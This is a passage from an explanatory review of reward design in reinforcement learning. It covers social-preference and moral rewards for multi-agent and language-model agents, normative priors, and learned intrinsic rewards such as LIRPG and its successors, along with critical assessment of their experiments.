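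In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds with these four agents and earned 10 cents a point. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both 45° agents, even the clumsy one, to both selfish agents. Of the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it was worse at taking their coins.

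A later study gave 301 people one round with a single agent and then let them choose between playing again with that agent and playing alone. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted the choice better than the score did. This is good evidence that people welcomed the behaviour the formula produced. The study also modestly tested transfer, because the agents had trained only against copies of themselves before meeting people, though the game was the same. But a person can prefer a partner that doesn't take their money without endorsing equal sharing in general. Hughes and colleagues measured total reward, equality and how long the apples lasted, and these measures don't show whether people would accept a harvest policed by constant fines.

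### Rewarding influence over others

A person can write a social reward by hand without stating a preference about how anyone should be treated. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for changing what other agents do. The influence of agent k on agent j is

c = KL[ p(j's action | k's action) ‖ p(j's action) ]

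The first probability depends on what k did, while the second averages over everything k might have done instead. KL measures the gap between them. Agent k learns from a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and its influence on all the other agents.

Suppose j goes north 90% of the time when k moves and 10% of the time when k stays still, and k does each half the time. On average j goes north 50% of the time. When k moves, its influence is

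0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

If j ignored k, the influence would be 0. But if k's approach frightened j away, so that j went north only 10% of the time, the influence would again be 0.37. The formula therefore gives k the same reward for chasing j away from an apple as for leading j to one.

Even so, the influence reward improved cooperation. In both Cleanup and Harvest, groups with influencers earned significantly more reward than groups of ordinary agents, and more than groups whose agents could see one another's actions but got no influence reward. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was heading for an apple, so its movement signalled to a neighbour that there was an apple outside the neighbour's field of view, and the neighbour responded.

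Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence might be uncooperative in other environments. In a second experiment, they rewarded agents only for influence exerted through messages, which the receiving agent could ignore. The receiver learned how to act purely from its extrinsic reward, so it had reason to respond only to messages that helped it. This makes harmful influence less likely, but the game's rewards still determine what cooperation consists of.

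### Judging others by one's own rewards

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both require each agent to know what rewards the others received. A simulation can supply those numbers, but a delivery robot cannot look up how much a pedestrian minds being blocked. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. The agent then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place. These estimates go into the usual social formulas.

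Some versions add an estimate of future earnings, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor by its past earnings alone, even though apples are about to grow for it.

One test was Escape Room, a game in which some agents must each lose 1 point to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. With five agents, three must pull at once, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Agents without a social reward never learned to pull. The best self-referenced agents reached 17 without seeing anyone else's reward.

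In Cleanup, a group's total harvest does not show how evenly its agents shared the apples and the cleaning. The most productive agents knew the others' true rewards and learned from a bonus for the others' average gains. Their groups collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Groups of self-referenced agents with inequity aversion collected about 12% fewer apples, but each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

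Inequity aversion did worse with the true rewards. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents stopped eating altogether, which kept them equal but earned them nothing. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards made an agent that had just eaten seem further ahead of a cleaner than it really was.

When agents could see only the part of the map around them, the version of the method that put inequity aversion in the reward collapsed, because its estimate of future prospects was misleading. Agents kept cooperating under another version, which used the estimates to adjust the policy update instead of the reward. In Harvest, agents with access to true rewards could still produce more. An agent that ignored everyone else scored highest in that game on a measure combining output with equality, so the social reward does not explain good welfare there.

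In another experiment, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did. No method gave those two more apples, whether it used true or estimated rewards. Self-reference assumes that others want what the agent wants, which is often false for people with different tastes.

### Utilitarian and deontological rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) used moral philosophy to write rewards for utilitarian and deontological agents. A utilitarian judges an action by the total good it produces, while a deontologist judges it by whether it violates a duty. The Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, illustrates the difference. Suppose the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

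A utilitarian reward can be the sum of both players' points. A deontological reward can be a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

| This round | Own points | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 4 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

Cooperating raises the utilitarian reward by 2 whatever the partner does, so a utilitarian agent keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects, and gets 0 points every round while the partner gets 4. The deontological fine makes the agent cooperate with a cooperative partner but gives it no reason to prefer either action after a defection. If the designer adds the agent's own points to the reward and sets the fine above 1, an agent that considers one round at a time will cooperate after cooperation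 and defect after defection, which makes it much harder to exploit.

The weakness also appears outside this toy case. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) summarises earlier studies of morally aligned language models in such games, which found that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may leave models more open to exploitation by selfish agents. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Someone who cares only about total welfare would not mind the 4 points going to the wrong player, but most people would.

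### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant and colleagues moved to language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). According to *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026), they used a separate reward function for each moral framework, and the model applied what it had learned to similar games. An and Du doubt that this shows generalisation, because training was long and the test games resembled the training games.

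A written moral formula can also shape a language model without serving as a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used formulas from economics for a selfish player and a morally motivated one. The researchers calculated the best strategy under each formula in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and trained GPT-4o to imitate it. The formulas only determined the answers to imitate, and the model never explored or received rewards.

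An and Du wanted a model to apply a moral framework to everyday dilemmas. They took 680 scenarios in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the labels. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

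The researchers kept 171 scenarios on which the frameworks disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each framework. An answer earned 3 points for the labelled action, −1 for the other action and −3 if the decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords in its reasoning, up to a limit of 2. The limit keeps vocabulary from outweighing the decision, since a wrong choice can earn at most 1 point, less than the 3 for a right choice with no keywords.

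They calculated the alignment score in two steps. The raw score s for a framework is the total probability that the model gives to the actions with that framework's label, divided by the number of such actions. The final score compares the frameworks with one another:

score(f) = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

The sum runs over all three frameworks, and the constant τ controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences. The three scores always add up to 1.

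| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The final score shows how far a model favours one framework over the other two, and it magnifies the difference, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96.4% of the time. If τ is 0.1 and the model's raw scores are 0.9 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for each of the others, its final utilitarian score is 0.965. If all three raw scores were 0.9, each final score would be 0.333.

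An and Du also report the best score each model reached during training, measured on the same 50 test scenarios. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined, so its best score overstates how well it did by the end. The test scenarios were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training scenarios and had the same two-option format, which makes them a weaker test than a new setting would be.

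Training on virtue ethics never raised the virtue score above its starting point of 0.586. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the score had plenty of room to improve. No human judged whether the trained models' decisions were desirable. The annotators had already disagreed about these scenarios, and the labels record one language model's reading of each framework.

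### When a stated value needs a learned detector

No sensor can directly detect whether an agent is behaving considerately. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier instead. They trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier takes a description of an action and gives two scores, one for how normative the action is (how well it fits the society's norms) and one for how non-normative it is.

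The researchers combined these scores with the task reward in three ways:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by the normative score.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by the normative score minus the non-normative score.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and uses the same difference to adjust the agent's preference for each action before it chooses.

They tested the agents in three text-based worlds. In a superhero world, the shortest way to stop a bank robbery involved beating an informant and shooting the robbers. An agent with only the task reward favoured that route, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. In a post office, an agent lost the reward for one form each time it helped a customer. Only GG-shaped helped customers often, and its task score was about 40% of the highest.

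The formulas may explain why the other two didn't help. Multiplying a task reward of 0 by any normative score still gives 0, so the agent gets no reward for a kind act that earns nothing in the task. The designer had stated the value and built a detector for it, but the multiplication cancelled its effect in these cases.

The detector was also unreliable. On average, it rated "make fun of others" as more normative than non-normative (0.324 against 0.202) and "go south" as less normative than non-normative (0.279 against 0.365). Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and the same action earned different rewards depending on its wording. With one set of descriptions, the superhero agent mixed peaceful and violent actions. The researchers decided which actions counted as normative when they measured the results, and the comic reflects the manners of one society at one time.

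### Is rewarded conduct moral conduct?

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that researchers call agents moral too readily. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that compares standards such as morality, law and self-interest. An action can be right by one standard and wrong by another. An agent that maximises its reward has acted well by whatever standard the reward represents, which need not be morality.

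A 2016 paper by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman describes an agent that is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one possible state of the world, killing three people earns the higher "ethical" reward. Killing is therefore the right action in that state under the model, which shows that calling a reward ethical does little to ensure that it favors ethical behavior.

Knoks and Slavkovik mainly object to combining task success and moral penalties in one number, because this leaves no separate moral standard by which to judge the agent. Rewards in this field often combine the two. Inequity aversion, for example, adds fairness penalties to the reward for collecting apples, so an agent that maximises the sum will accept some unfairness for enough apples. A single number also hides the reasons for an action. People usually weigh several reasons, such as a promise to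 a friend against the life of a drowning child, and can cite them afterwards to justify what they did, but the fact that an action maximised the reward does not justify it.

Designers can reply that they don't need the agent to be moral in this full sense, only to meet a standard that people have stated and can debate. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves note that researchers who study norms in groups of agents often work this way, stipulating a set of norms and calling behaviour moral if it complies. A hand-written reward suits this approach because its terms are separate, so anyone can remove the apple term from the inequity formula and score an agent on the fairness penalties alone.

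Keeping several rewards separate during training answers more of the objection. Knoks and Slavkovik look more favourably on work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give an agent one reward for each value and rank the values by importance. The agent satisfies the highest value first and then the next. A fixed ranking is still too rigid, because a promise that matters less than a child's life may matter more than a smaller benefit to the same child. The designer would have to specify when the order changes, which takes the kind of judgement the formula was meant to replace.

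## How did Zheng and colleagues get an agent to learn its own intrinsic reward?

Zheng and colleagues had their agent learn its intrinsic reward as well as how to act, instead of using a formula written by people. Their 2018 algorithm, LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), computes the intrinsic reward with a neural network and adjusts that network so that an agent learning from the reward earns a higher extrinsic return. LIRPG is a gradient method for the optimal reward problem, which researchers had first approached by trying candidate rewards one at a time.

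### From trying every reward to following a gradient

Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search in the box world was slow. Simulating 200 lifetimes for each of the 54,000 candidate rewards would take 216 billion steps, and the researchers also had to try several settings of the agent's learning rate and of how often it acted at random. The search produced a reward with seven numbers, one for each combination of hunger and box status it could distinguish. A neural network can have thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody could find them this way.

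*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) described a more efficient method for agents that plan. A planning agent has a model of what each action leads to. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead, gives each available action a score Q based on the rewards it expects to follow, and favours actions with higher scores. This fixed calculation turns the reward into a policy, so changing the reward's parameters changes the policy directly.

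This let Sorg and colleagues split the problem in two. Ordinary policy gradient methods already estimate how the designer's return changes with the probabilities of the actions. What remained was to find how those probabilities change with the reward, which requires the gradient of each score. For a planner that looks d steps ahead, the gradient is

∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R(o, a) + γ · Σ T(o′ | o, a) · ∇Q_(d−1)(o′, b)

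Here o is the current observation, R is the agent's reward, T is the model's probability of observing o′ next, b is the best action at o′, and the sum runs over the possible next observations. The calculation follows the same branches as the planning. If the best path crosses a square two moves from now, raising the reward for that square by 0.1 raises the path's score by 0.1γ².

The agent can adjust its reward this way during a single lifetime. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the reward settles at a stable point. That point is typically a local optimum, so a better reward may exist.

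They tested the method on the worm-eating bird's grid. In the first version, the bird could always see the worm, which was never more than six steps away, so a planner that looked six steps ahead gained nothing from a different reward. Planners that looked fewer steps ahead ate far more worms when they adapted their reward than when they kept the task reward. In another version, they gave the agents a model of the grid that wrongly left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the agents still reached the best possible return, because a flexible enough reward can make up for a wrong model.

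In all this work, gradient ascent adjusted only the reward. Guo and others extended the approach to Atari games in 2016, but Zheng and colleagues note that this version still relied on a planner and used the game's emulator as its model. Most modern reinforcement learning agents have no such model. They start with a random policy and change it through experience, so no fixed calculation leads from the reward to the next action. Zheng and colleagues instead differentiated the policy gradient update, which is a fixed calculation from the reward to the next change in the policy.

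### One iteration of LIRPG

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, as before, and η for those of the intrinsic reward network, which gives a reward r_η(s, a) for taking action a in state s. From any time step t, the agent has three returns:

G_ex(t) = Σ γ^(i−t) · r_ex(i)

G_in(t) = Σ γ^(i−t) · r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ)

G_ex+in(t) = G_ex(t) + λ · G_in(t)

Each sum runs over the steps i from t to the end of the episode. The paper prints the exponent in the second line as t − i, which would make later rewards count for more instead of less. This is a slip, since the derivation that follows uses i − t.

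An iteration begins with the agent playing under its current policy and recording the trajectory. It then updates the policy on the mixed return:

θ′ = θ + α · G_ex+in(t) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

So far this is ordinary policy gradient training with an extra reward. The algorithm next has to work out how a further small change in the new parameters θ′ would affect the extrinsic return. The direct way is to play another episode with the new policy, which would double the amount of play needed. LIRPG reuses the recorded episode and reweights it instead:

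∇_θ′ J_ex ≈ G_ex(t) · ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t)

This is called importance sampling. If the old policy took an action 50% of the time and the new one takes it 55% of the time, the action counts 1.1 times as much. The ratio corrects for the choice of that action, but not for the different states and later rewards the new policy would have led to, so the estimate is good only while the two policies stay close. A conference reviewer of the paper pointed out that dividing by a small probability can also produce a huge gradient. Zheng and colleagues capped the size of the gradients in their experiments.

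The algorithm also needs to know how θ′ depended on the intrinsic reward. In the policy update, neither the old parameters θ nor the extrinsic return of the recorded episode changes with η, so only the intrinsic part remains:

∇_η θ′ = α · λ · [ Σ γ^(i−t) · ∇_η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The chain rule multiplies the two results, and the reward network takes a step of size β in the direction of the product:

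∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ′ J_ex · ∇_η θ′

η′ = η + β · ∇_η J_ex

The product is the meta-gradient. It is positive for a given intrinsic reward if making that reward slightly larger would have changed the policy in a way that raises the extrinsic return. The next iteration starts from θ′ and η′.

The algorithm trains the policy on both rewards, but it trains the reward network only on the extrinsic one. If it trained the network to increase the mixed return, the network could increase that return just by giving higher rewards whatever the agent did.

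### The same update on the flowerbed

Suppose the delivery robot chooses once between the short route through the flowers and the long route around them. Its probability of choosing the short route is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The extrinsic returns are 0.729 for the short route and 0.590 for the long one, a gap of 0.1385 before rounding. The intrinsic rewards for the two routes, η_short and η_long, both start at 0, and α and λ are both 1.

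At θ = 0 the sigmoid has a slope of 0.25. Averaged over both routes, the policy update is

θ′ = 0 + 0.25 × (0.1385 + η_short − η_long) = 0.0346

The robot now takes the short route 50.9% of the time. The slope of the sigmoid has hardly changed, so raising θ′ further would increase the extrinsic return at a rate of 0.25 × 0.1385 = 0.0346. Raising η_short raises θ′ at a rate of 0.25. The meta-gradient for the short route is therefore

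0.0346 × 0.25 = +0.0087

For the long route it is −0.0087. LIRPG learns to pay the robot for trampling the flowers and to charge it for going round.

In practice each episode covers only one route, which makes the meta-gradient noisy. A2C and PPO, the two training methods that Zheng and colleagues used, reduce this noise with a second network that predicts the average return, which here is 0.660. An episode on the short route beats the average by 0.069 and gives η_short a meta-gradient of +0.0173. An episode on the long route falls short by the same amount and gives η_long a meta-gradient of −0.0173. The robot takes each route half the time, so the averages are again +0.0087 for η_short and −0.0087 for η_long. Both returns are positive, so without the prediction the algorithm would raise the intrinsic reward of whichever route the robot had just taken, by 0.176 per unit of β for the short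 route and 0.144 for the long one.

This calculation doesn't include the gardener's wish. If the designer changes the extrinsic reward to include a penalty of 0.5 for entering the bed, the short route's return becomes 0.279 and the meta-gradient on that route's intrinsic reward becomes −0.0194, so LIRPG learns to discourage trampling.

If the designer instead leaves the extrinsic reward unchanged and puts the penalty into the intrinsic reward as a starting value, η_short begins at −0.45 after discounting. The meta-gradient is still +0.0086, so training starts to shrink the penalty. In any task, training adjusts the learned intrinsic reward to increase the extrinsic reward, whatever that extrinsic reward measures.

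### Results on Atari games

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C (advantage actor-critic) on 15 Atari games. The extrinsic reward was the change in the game's score. The reward network took the last four screens as input and produced a number between −1 and 1 for every possible action. They trained each agent five times per game, for 50 million time steps each time.

The agents with a learned reward did better than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on nine of them. Zheng and colleagues also compared them with agents that received two hand-designed bonuses, a live bonus, which is a constant reward for every time step survived, and pixel-SimHash, a curiosity bonus for reaching screens the agent has rarely seen. The table shows how much better LIRPG did than each alternative, on a scale normalised by human scores.

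| Game | Against plain A2C | Against the live bonus | Against pixel-SimHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpNDown | 189% | 179% | 62% |
| Asterix | 44% | −7% | 5% |
| Tennis | 31% | 6% | 32% |
| BeamRider | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| DemonAttack | 9% | 38% | 7% |
| SpaceInvaders | 5% | −11% | 11% |
| Atlantis | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Median of all 15 | 14% | 6% | 7% |

LIRPG beat the live bonus, a constant reward for staying alive, on every game except Asterix and SpaceInvaders, but its median advantage over the bonus was less than half of its advantage over plain A2C. In Asterix, the live bonus helped more than the learned reward did, so the 44% gain there is little evidence that LIRPG learned anything subtle. Many Atari games involve shooting and dodging, and an agent that survives longer has more chances to score. In UpNDown, however, the live bonus accounts for almost none of LIRPG's gain.

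The researchers also looked at what the reward network had learned. For each game, they took a good run, stopped all learning and recorded another 100,000 steps. The reward for most actions varied a lot during play, which suggests that the network had learned more than a fixed reward for each action. The agent also chose actions with higher average rewards more often. The researchers say this evidence is indirect. An untrained network would also give different rewards on different screens, so the variation doesn't show that the network was responding to anything useful.

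### Results on delayed-reward robot tasks

The second set of experiments used five simulated bodies from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The agent controls their joints and receives reward largely for moving forward. The researchers trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They made the tasks harder by giving the agent its accumulated reward only every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The main results are for a delay of 20 steps, with ten runs of one million steps on each task.

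LIRPG improved on plain PPO in four of the five tasks and did worse in Ant. A live bonus helped in Hopper and Walker2d, but LIRPG beat the live bonus in every task except HalfCheetah, where the two were about equal. The paper doesn't explain why LIRPG did worse in Ant, and one reviewer listed this among the paper's weaknesses.

In a further test, Zheng and colleagues trained the policy on the learned reward alone, using the extrinsic reward only to train the reward network. The agents did about as well as they had with both rewards in three tasks, worse in Hopper, and better in HalfCheetah. An agent trained only on a live bonus would have had no reason to move forward.

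This is the paper's best evidence that the content of the learned reward matters. Agents with five different bodies could not have learned to move from a reward unrelated to progress, so the network must have learned something about the task. The two conditions may have produced similar results because the policy was learning mostly from the intrinsic reward in both. When the researchers combined the rewards, they multiplied the extrinsic reward by 0.01 and left the intrinsic one at full weight.

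### How fair were the comparisons?

On the Atari games, the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another weight, which balances two parts of the reward module's training, and reported the best result for each game. LIRPG therefore had up to 24 settings per game, while plain A2C ran once with its default settings. The researchers kept those defaults in both agents so that only the intrinsic reward would differ, but choosing the best of up to 24 results also gives LIRPG an advantage.

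To estimate roughly how much selection could matter, suppose none of the 24 settings helped, each had five runs, and scores varied by about 10% from run to run. The average of five runs would then have a standard error of 4.5%, and the best of the 24 averages would typically be nearly 9% too high by luck alone. Six of the 15 games showed gains of 9% or less over plain A2C. Selection can't plausibly explain the result for UpNDown, but it might explain several of the smaller gains.

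The researchers tuned the live bonus less. They tried four sizes, from 0.001 to 1, on only Amidar and MsPacman, and used the best one, 0.01, in all 15 games. Choosing a size for each game might have closed more of the gap. For pixel-SimHash, they used the settings from the paper that introduced it.

The MuJoCo comparison was stricter on LIRPG because the researchers picked the best size of live bonus for each task but used the same LIRPG settings throughout. LIRPG still did better in four tasks, so these results deserve more weight than the Atari results, even though they cover fewer tasks.

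The choice of games also affects how far the results generalise. Zheng and colleagues chose games in which A2C was known to perform well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. This excluded games that A2C failed at altogether, the games in which a designer would most want help.

Neither the preprint, in its main text or appendix, nor the conference paper reports a run in which an agent learned from a random intrinsic reward. A live bonus is constant, so it can't show whether a fluctuating reward would have helped by disturbing the policy. The test would have been easy to set up, because LIRPG's reward network starts with random values and setting β to 0 would keep the reward random for the whole run.

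One reviewer called the derivation "hardly convincing" and wanted a simple simulation showing why a changed reward should speed up learning. Another asked for a comparison with a different form of intrinsic reward. The conference paper includes the pixel-SimHash results, which the preprint lacks.

The experiments also provide little evidence about human preferences. In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues say that rewards are hard to define for some tasks, such as satisfying the people an agent interacts with. But they tested LIRPG only on game scores and simulated movement, where the extrinsic reward was already available.

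### Looking one update ahead

Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, placed LIRPG in a more general framework. A bi-level problem has one optimisation nested inside another:

- Inner problem: for a given η, find the policy θ*(η) that earns the most intrinsic reward.
- Outer problem: find the η for which θ*(η) earns the most extrinsic reward.

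Tuning a setting such as a learning rate has the same structure. Engineers train a model under each setting and then judge it on data they held back from training. η corresponds to the setting, and the extrinsic return corresponds to the score on the held-back data.

Solving the inner problem completely for every small change in η would take far too long, so LIRPG uses a single policy update instead. Zhang and colleagues wrote out the full gradient and showed that LIRPG keeps one of its terms. One of the missing terms accounts for the effect of η on earlier updates, which produced the parameters θ at the start of the iteration. LIRPG treats those parameters as fixed.

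LIRPG can therefore miss rewards that help only after a long period of learning, such as a reward for the early practice with empty boxes in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Until food appears, the extrinsic return is 0, so the meta-gradient, which is a multiple of that return, is also 0. LIRPG would have no signal for rewarding practice. Zheng and Oh later worked on a method that evaluates a reward over an agent's whole lifetime, described in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture* (2020).

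Zhang and colleagues proposed feeding the parameters of the reward network's last layer into the policy network. The policy then responds to a change in the reward without waiting for an update, and the algorithm can calculate the outer gradient through that connection. They also penalised any difference between the total intrinsic and extrinsic rewards over a stretch of play, to keep the two on a similar scale.

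For comparison, they ran Zheng and colleagues' own code on the standard MuJoCo tasks, which give the reward at every step. Over five runs per task, LIRPG did not improve on PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. Their own method learned more slowly at first on some tasks but performed better than both by the end.

This result limits the claim for LIRPG but doesn't contradict it, because the 2018 experiments used delayed rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse, but they object to using the delayed-reward tasks to test this. An agent in those tasks still receives a reward every 20 steps, whereas in a truly sparse task it receives nothing until it makes major progress.

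Their own method may owe some of its improvement to training the policy directly on the extrinsic reward, rather than to learning a better reward. The reward's parameters feed into the policy, so adjusting them to raise the extrinsic return also changes the policy directly. When they tested the gradient's terms separately on Hopper, the term that runs through this new connection worked best on its own, ahead of both the LIRPG term and all the terms together.

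### Matching the directions of two gradients

Two years later, a second group reran LIRPG. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a rival method, MBRD (motivation-based reward design). At each point in training, the extrinsic reward would move the policy's parameters in one direction and the intrinsic reward in another. MBRD adjusts the intrinsic reward to reduce the angle between these directions. LIRPG does something similar when its policy updates are small, because its meta-gradient favours intrinsic rewards that move the policy in the direction the extrinsic reward would.

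The main difference is that LIRPG learns a reward from raw observations and actions, whereas in MBRD a person first lists events that might matter, and the algorithm learns a weight for each one. In one 5 × 5 grid world, the events were eating an apple, which earned an extrinsic reward of 1, and eating poison, which earned −1. Both rewards came ten steps later. MBRD learned a positive weight for apples and a negative one for poison. In another world, the agent could eat only if it wasn't thirsty. MBRD learned a weight for drinking about as large as the one for eating, even though drinking earned no extrinsic reward.

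MBRD learned faster and scored higher than LIRPG in three grid worlds and in modified versions of two MuJoCo tasks, Hopper and Swimmer. Wang and colleagues report that LIRPG performed poorly with delayed rewards, especially in longer episodes. They explain that LIRPG's intrinsic reward is evaluated by the total extrinsic return, which makes it hard to tell which of many actions produced that return.

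Part of this advantage came from the events that people had chosen. The modified Hopper task withheld all reward until the end of the episode, but at every step MBRD still received an event indicating which of 11 ranges the original reward had fallen into. These events restored most of the information that the delay was supposed to hide. The grid-world results are more informative, although there too a person had told the algorithm to watch for apples, poison and water.

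Both reruns come from researchers who used LIRPG as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little incentive to find its best settings. Neither is a strict replication, because both used different tasks and rewards from the 2018 paper. Together they still suggest that LIRPG's gains depend heavily on the task.

### Later versions of the meta-gradient

LIRPG's derivation uses the gradient of the policy, ∇ log π, in two places, so it works only for agents trained by policy gradient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* removes this restriction. Its algorithm for learning rewards, ExploRS, starts from a meta-gradient much like LIRPG's but replaces both terms with simpler ones that need no policy gradient. ExploRS needs only trajectories from the agent's current policy, however that policy was learned, so it also works with agents that learn a table of values, for example, though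 it follows the exact gradient less closely.

Theorists have meanwhile returned to the full bi-level problem, in which the outer problem sets the reward's parameters and the inner problem trains the policy. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) studies how much experience an algorithm needs to solve it. A hypergradient is the gradient of the outer objective, accounting for how the inner solution responds to changes in the reward's parameters. The paper adds a bonus for randomness to the inner objective, scaled by a temperature τ. The best policy is then a Boltzmann policy, which gives every action some probability and favours those with higher values. Such a policy changes smoothly with the reward, whereas a policy that always takes the best action changes abruptly when a different action becomes the best.

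For the delivery robot, the probability of taking the short route under this kind of policy is the sigmoid of the difference in total reward divided by τ. If τ is 0.1 and the intrinsic rewards are 0, the probability is 80%. Raising the short route's intrinsic reward then increases the extrinsic return at a rate of 0.22 per unit of intrinsic reward. Solving the inner problem exactly therefore favors the same change as LIRPG's single update, which is to give the robot more reward for driving through the flowers.

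## How can a human preference get into a learned reward?

A reward network can learn a lot about a task without learning anything about what people want beyond the task's score. In 2020, Zheng, Oh and six co-workers tested how much knowledge such a reward can capture, using agents that learned over dozens to thousands of episodes. Preferences that the score leaves out have to come from another source, usually judgements of behaviour, which researchers have collected from people and from language models.

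### A reward trained over whole lifetimes

LIRPG looks only one policy update ahead, while the method in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture* looks ahead over a whole lifetime, a fixed number of episodes in which an agent starts with a random policy and learns. At the start of each lifetime, the algorithm draws a new task from a family of similar ones and discards the previous agent's policy. It keeps only the reward network, which it adjusts to raise the lifetime return, the discounted sum of extrinsic rewards across all the episodes.

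The agent learns only from the intrinsic reward. The network that produces this reward is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one step to the next. It takes in every state, action, extrinsic reward and episode ending since the lifetime began, so it can reward a square on the first visit but not on the second.

The meta-gradient resembles LIRPG's:

∇_η J = E[ G_life(t) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · ∇_η θ ]

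As before, η stands for the parameters of the reward network and θ for those of the policy. The last factor measures how the policy's parameters depend on the reward. G_life(t) is the extrinsic return from step t to the end of the lifetime. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the algorithm traces the effect of the reward through only five updates. A second recurrent network predicts the remaining extrinsic return. If an agent tries an unfamiliar object and loses points, this prediction can still rise, because the history now shows that the object is bad.

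One of the test worlds, Random ABC, shows why it matters to look beyond a single episode. A small room holds three objects, and reaching any of them ends the episode. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the environment picks a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. In a single episode, C is the best choice on average, since it is worth 0.25 and A is worth 0. But an agent that has tried both A and C can return to the better one for the remaining 48 episodes, earning 0.396 per episode on average. Trying A once therefore gives up 0.25 on average but gains about 7 points over the lifetime, before discounting, compared with always going to C.

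The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then to keep returning to the better one. It gave negative rewards for B throughout. The agents came close to a hand-written strategy that assumed from the start that B was always bad.

In a world with a hidden goal in one of four rooms, the learned reward encouraged agents to visit new squares until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Curiosity bonuses also encouraged exploration, but they hindered the agent once it had found the goal. In another world, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open a box. Picking up the key earned no extrinsic reward, and agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open any box. Agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as possible.

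The researchers also tried a world in which A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began giving negative rewards for going to the object that was currently best. This made the policy less fixed, so the agent adapted quickly to the swap.

Performance dropped when the researchers hid the history from the reward network. In the three worlds with objects, it also dropped when they trained the network on the return from single episodes. These worlds are tiny, and the training required a lot of experience. With the settings used for the four rooms, the network learned from roughly 500 million steps, while one agent's lifetime there lasts at most 20,000.

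### What to do and how to do it

The paper describes a policy as knowledge of how to behave and a reward as knowledge of what to achieve. A policy can be useful immediately, but a reward has an effect only after an agent has learned from it. Accordingly, a recurrent policy trained on the same family of tasks did better than the learned reward as long as the agent stayed the same.

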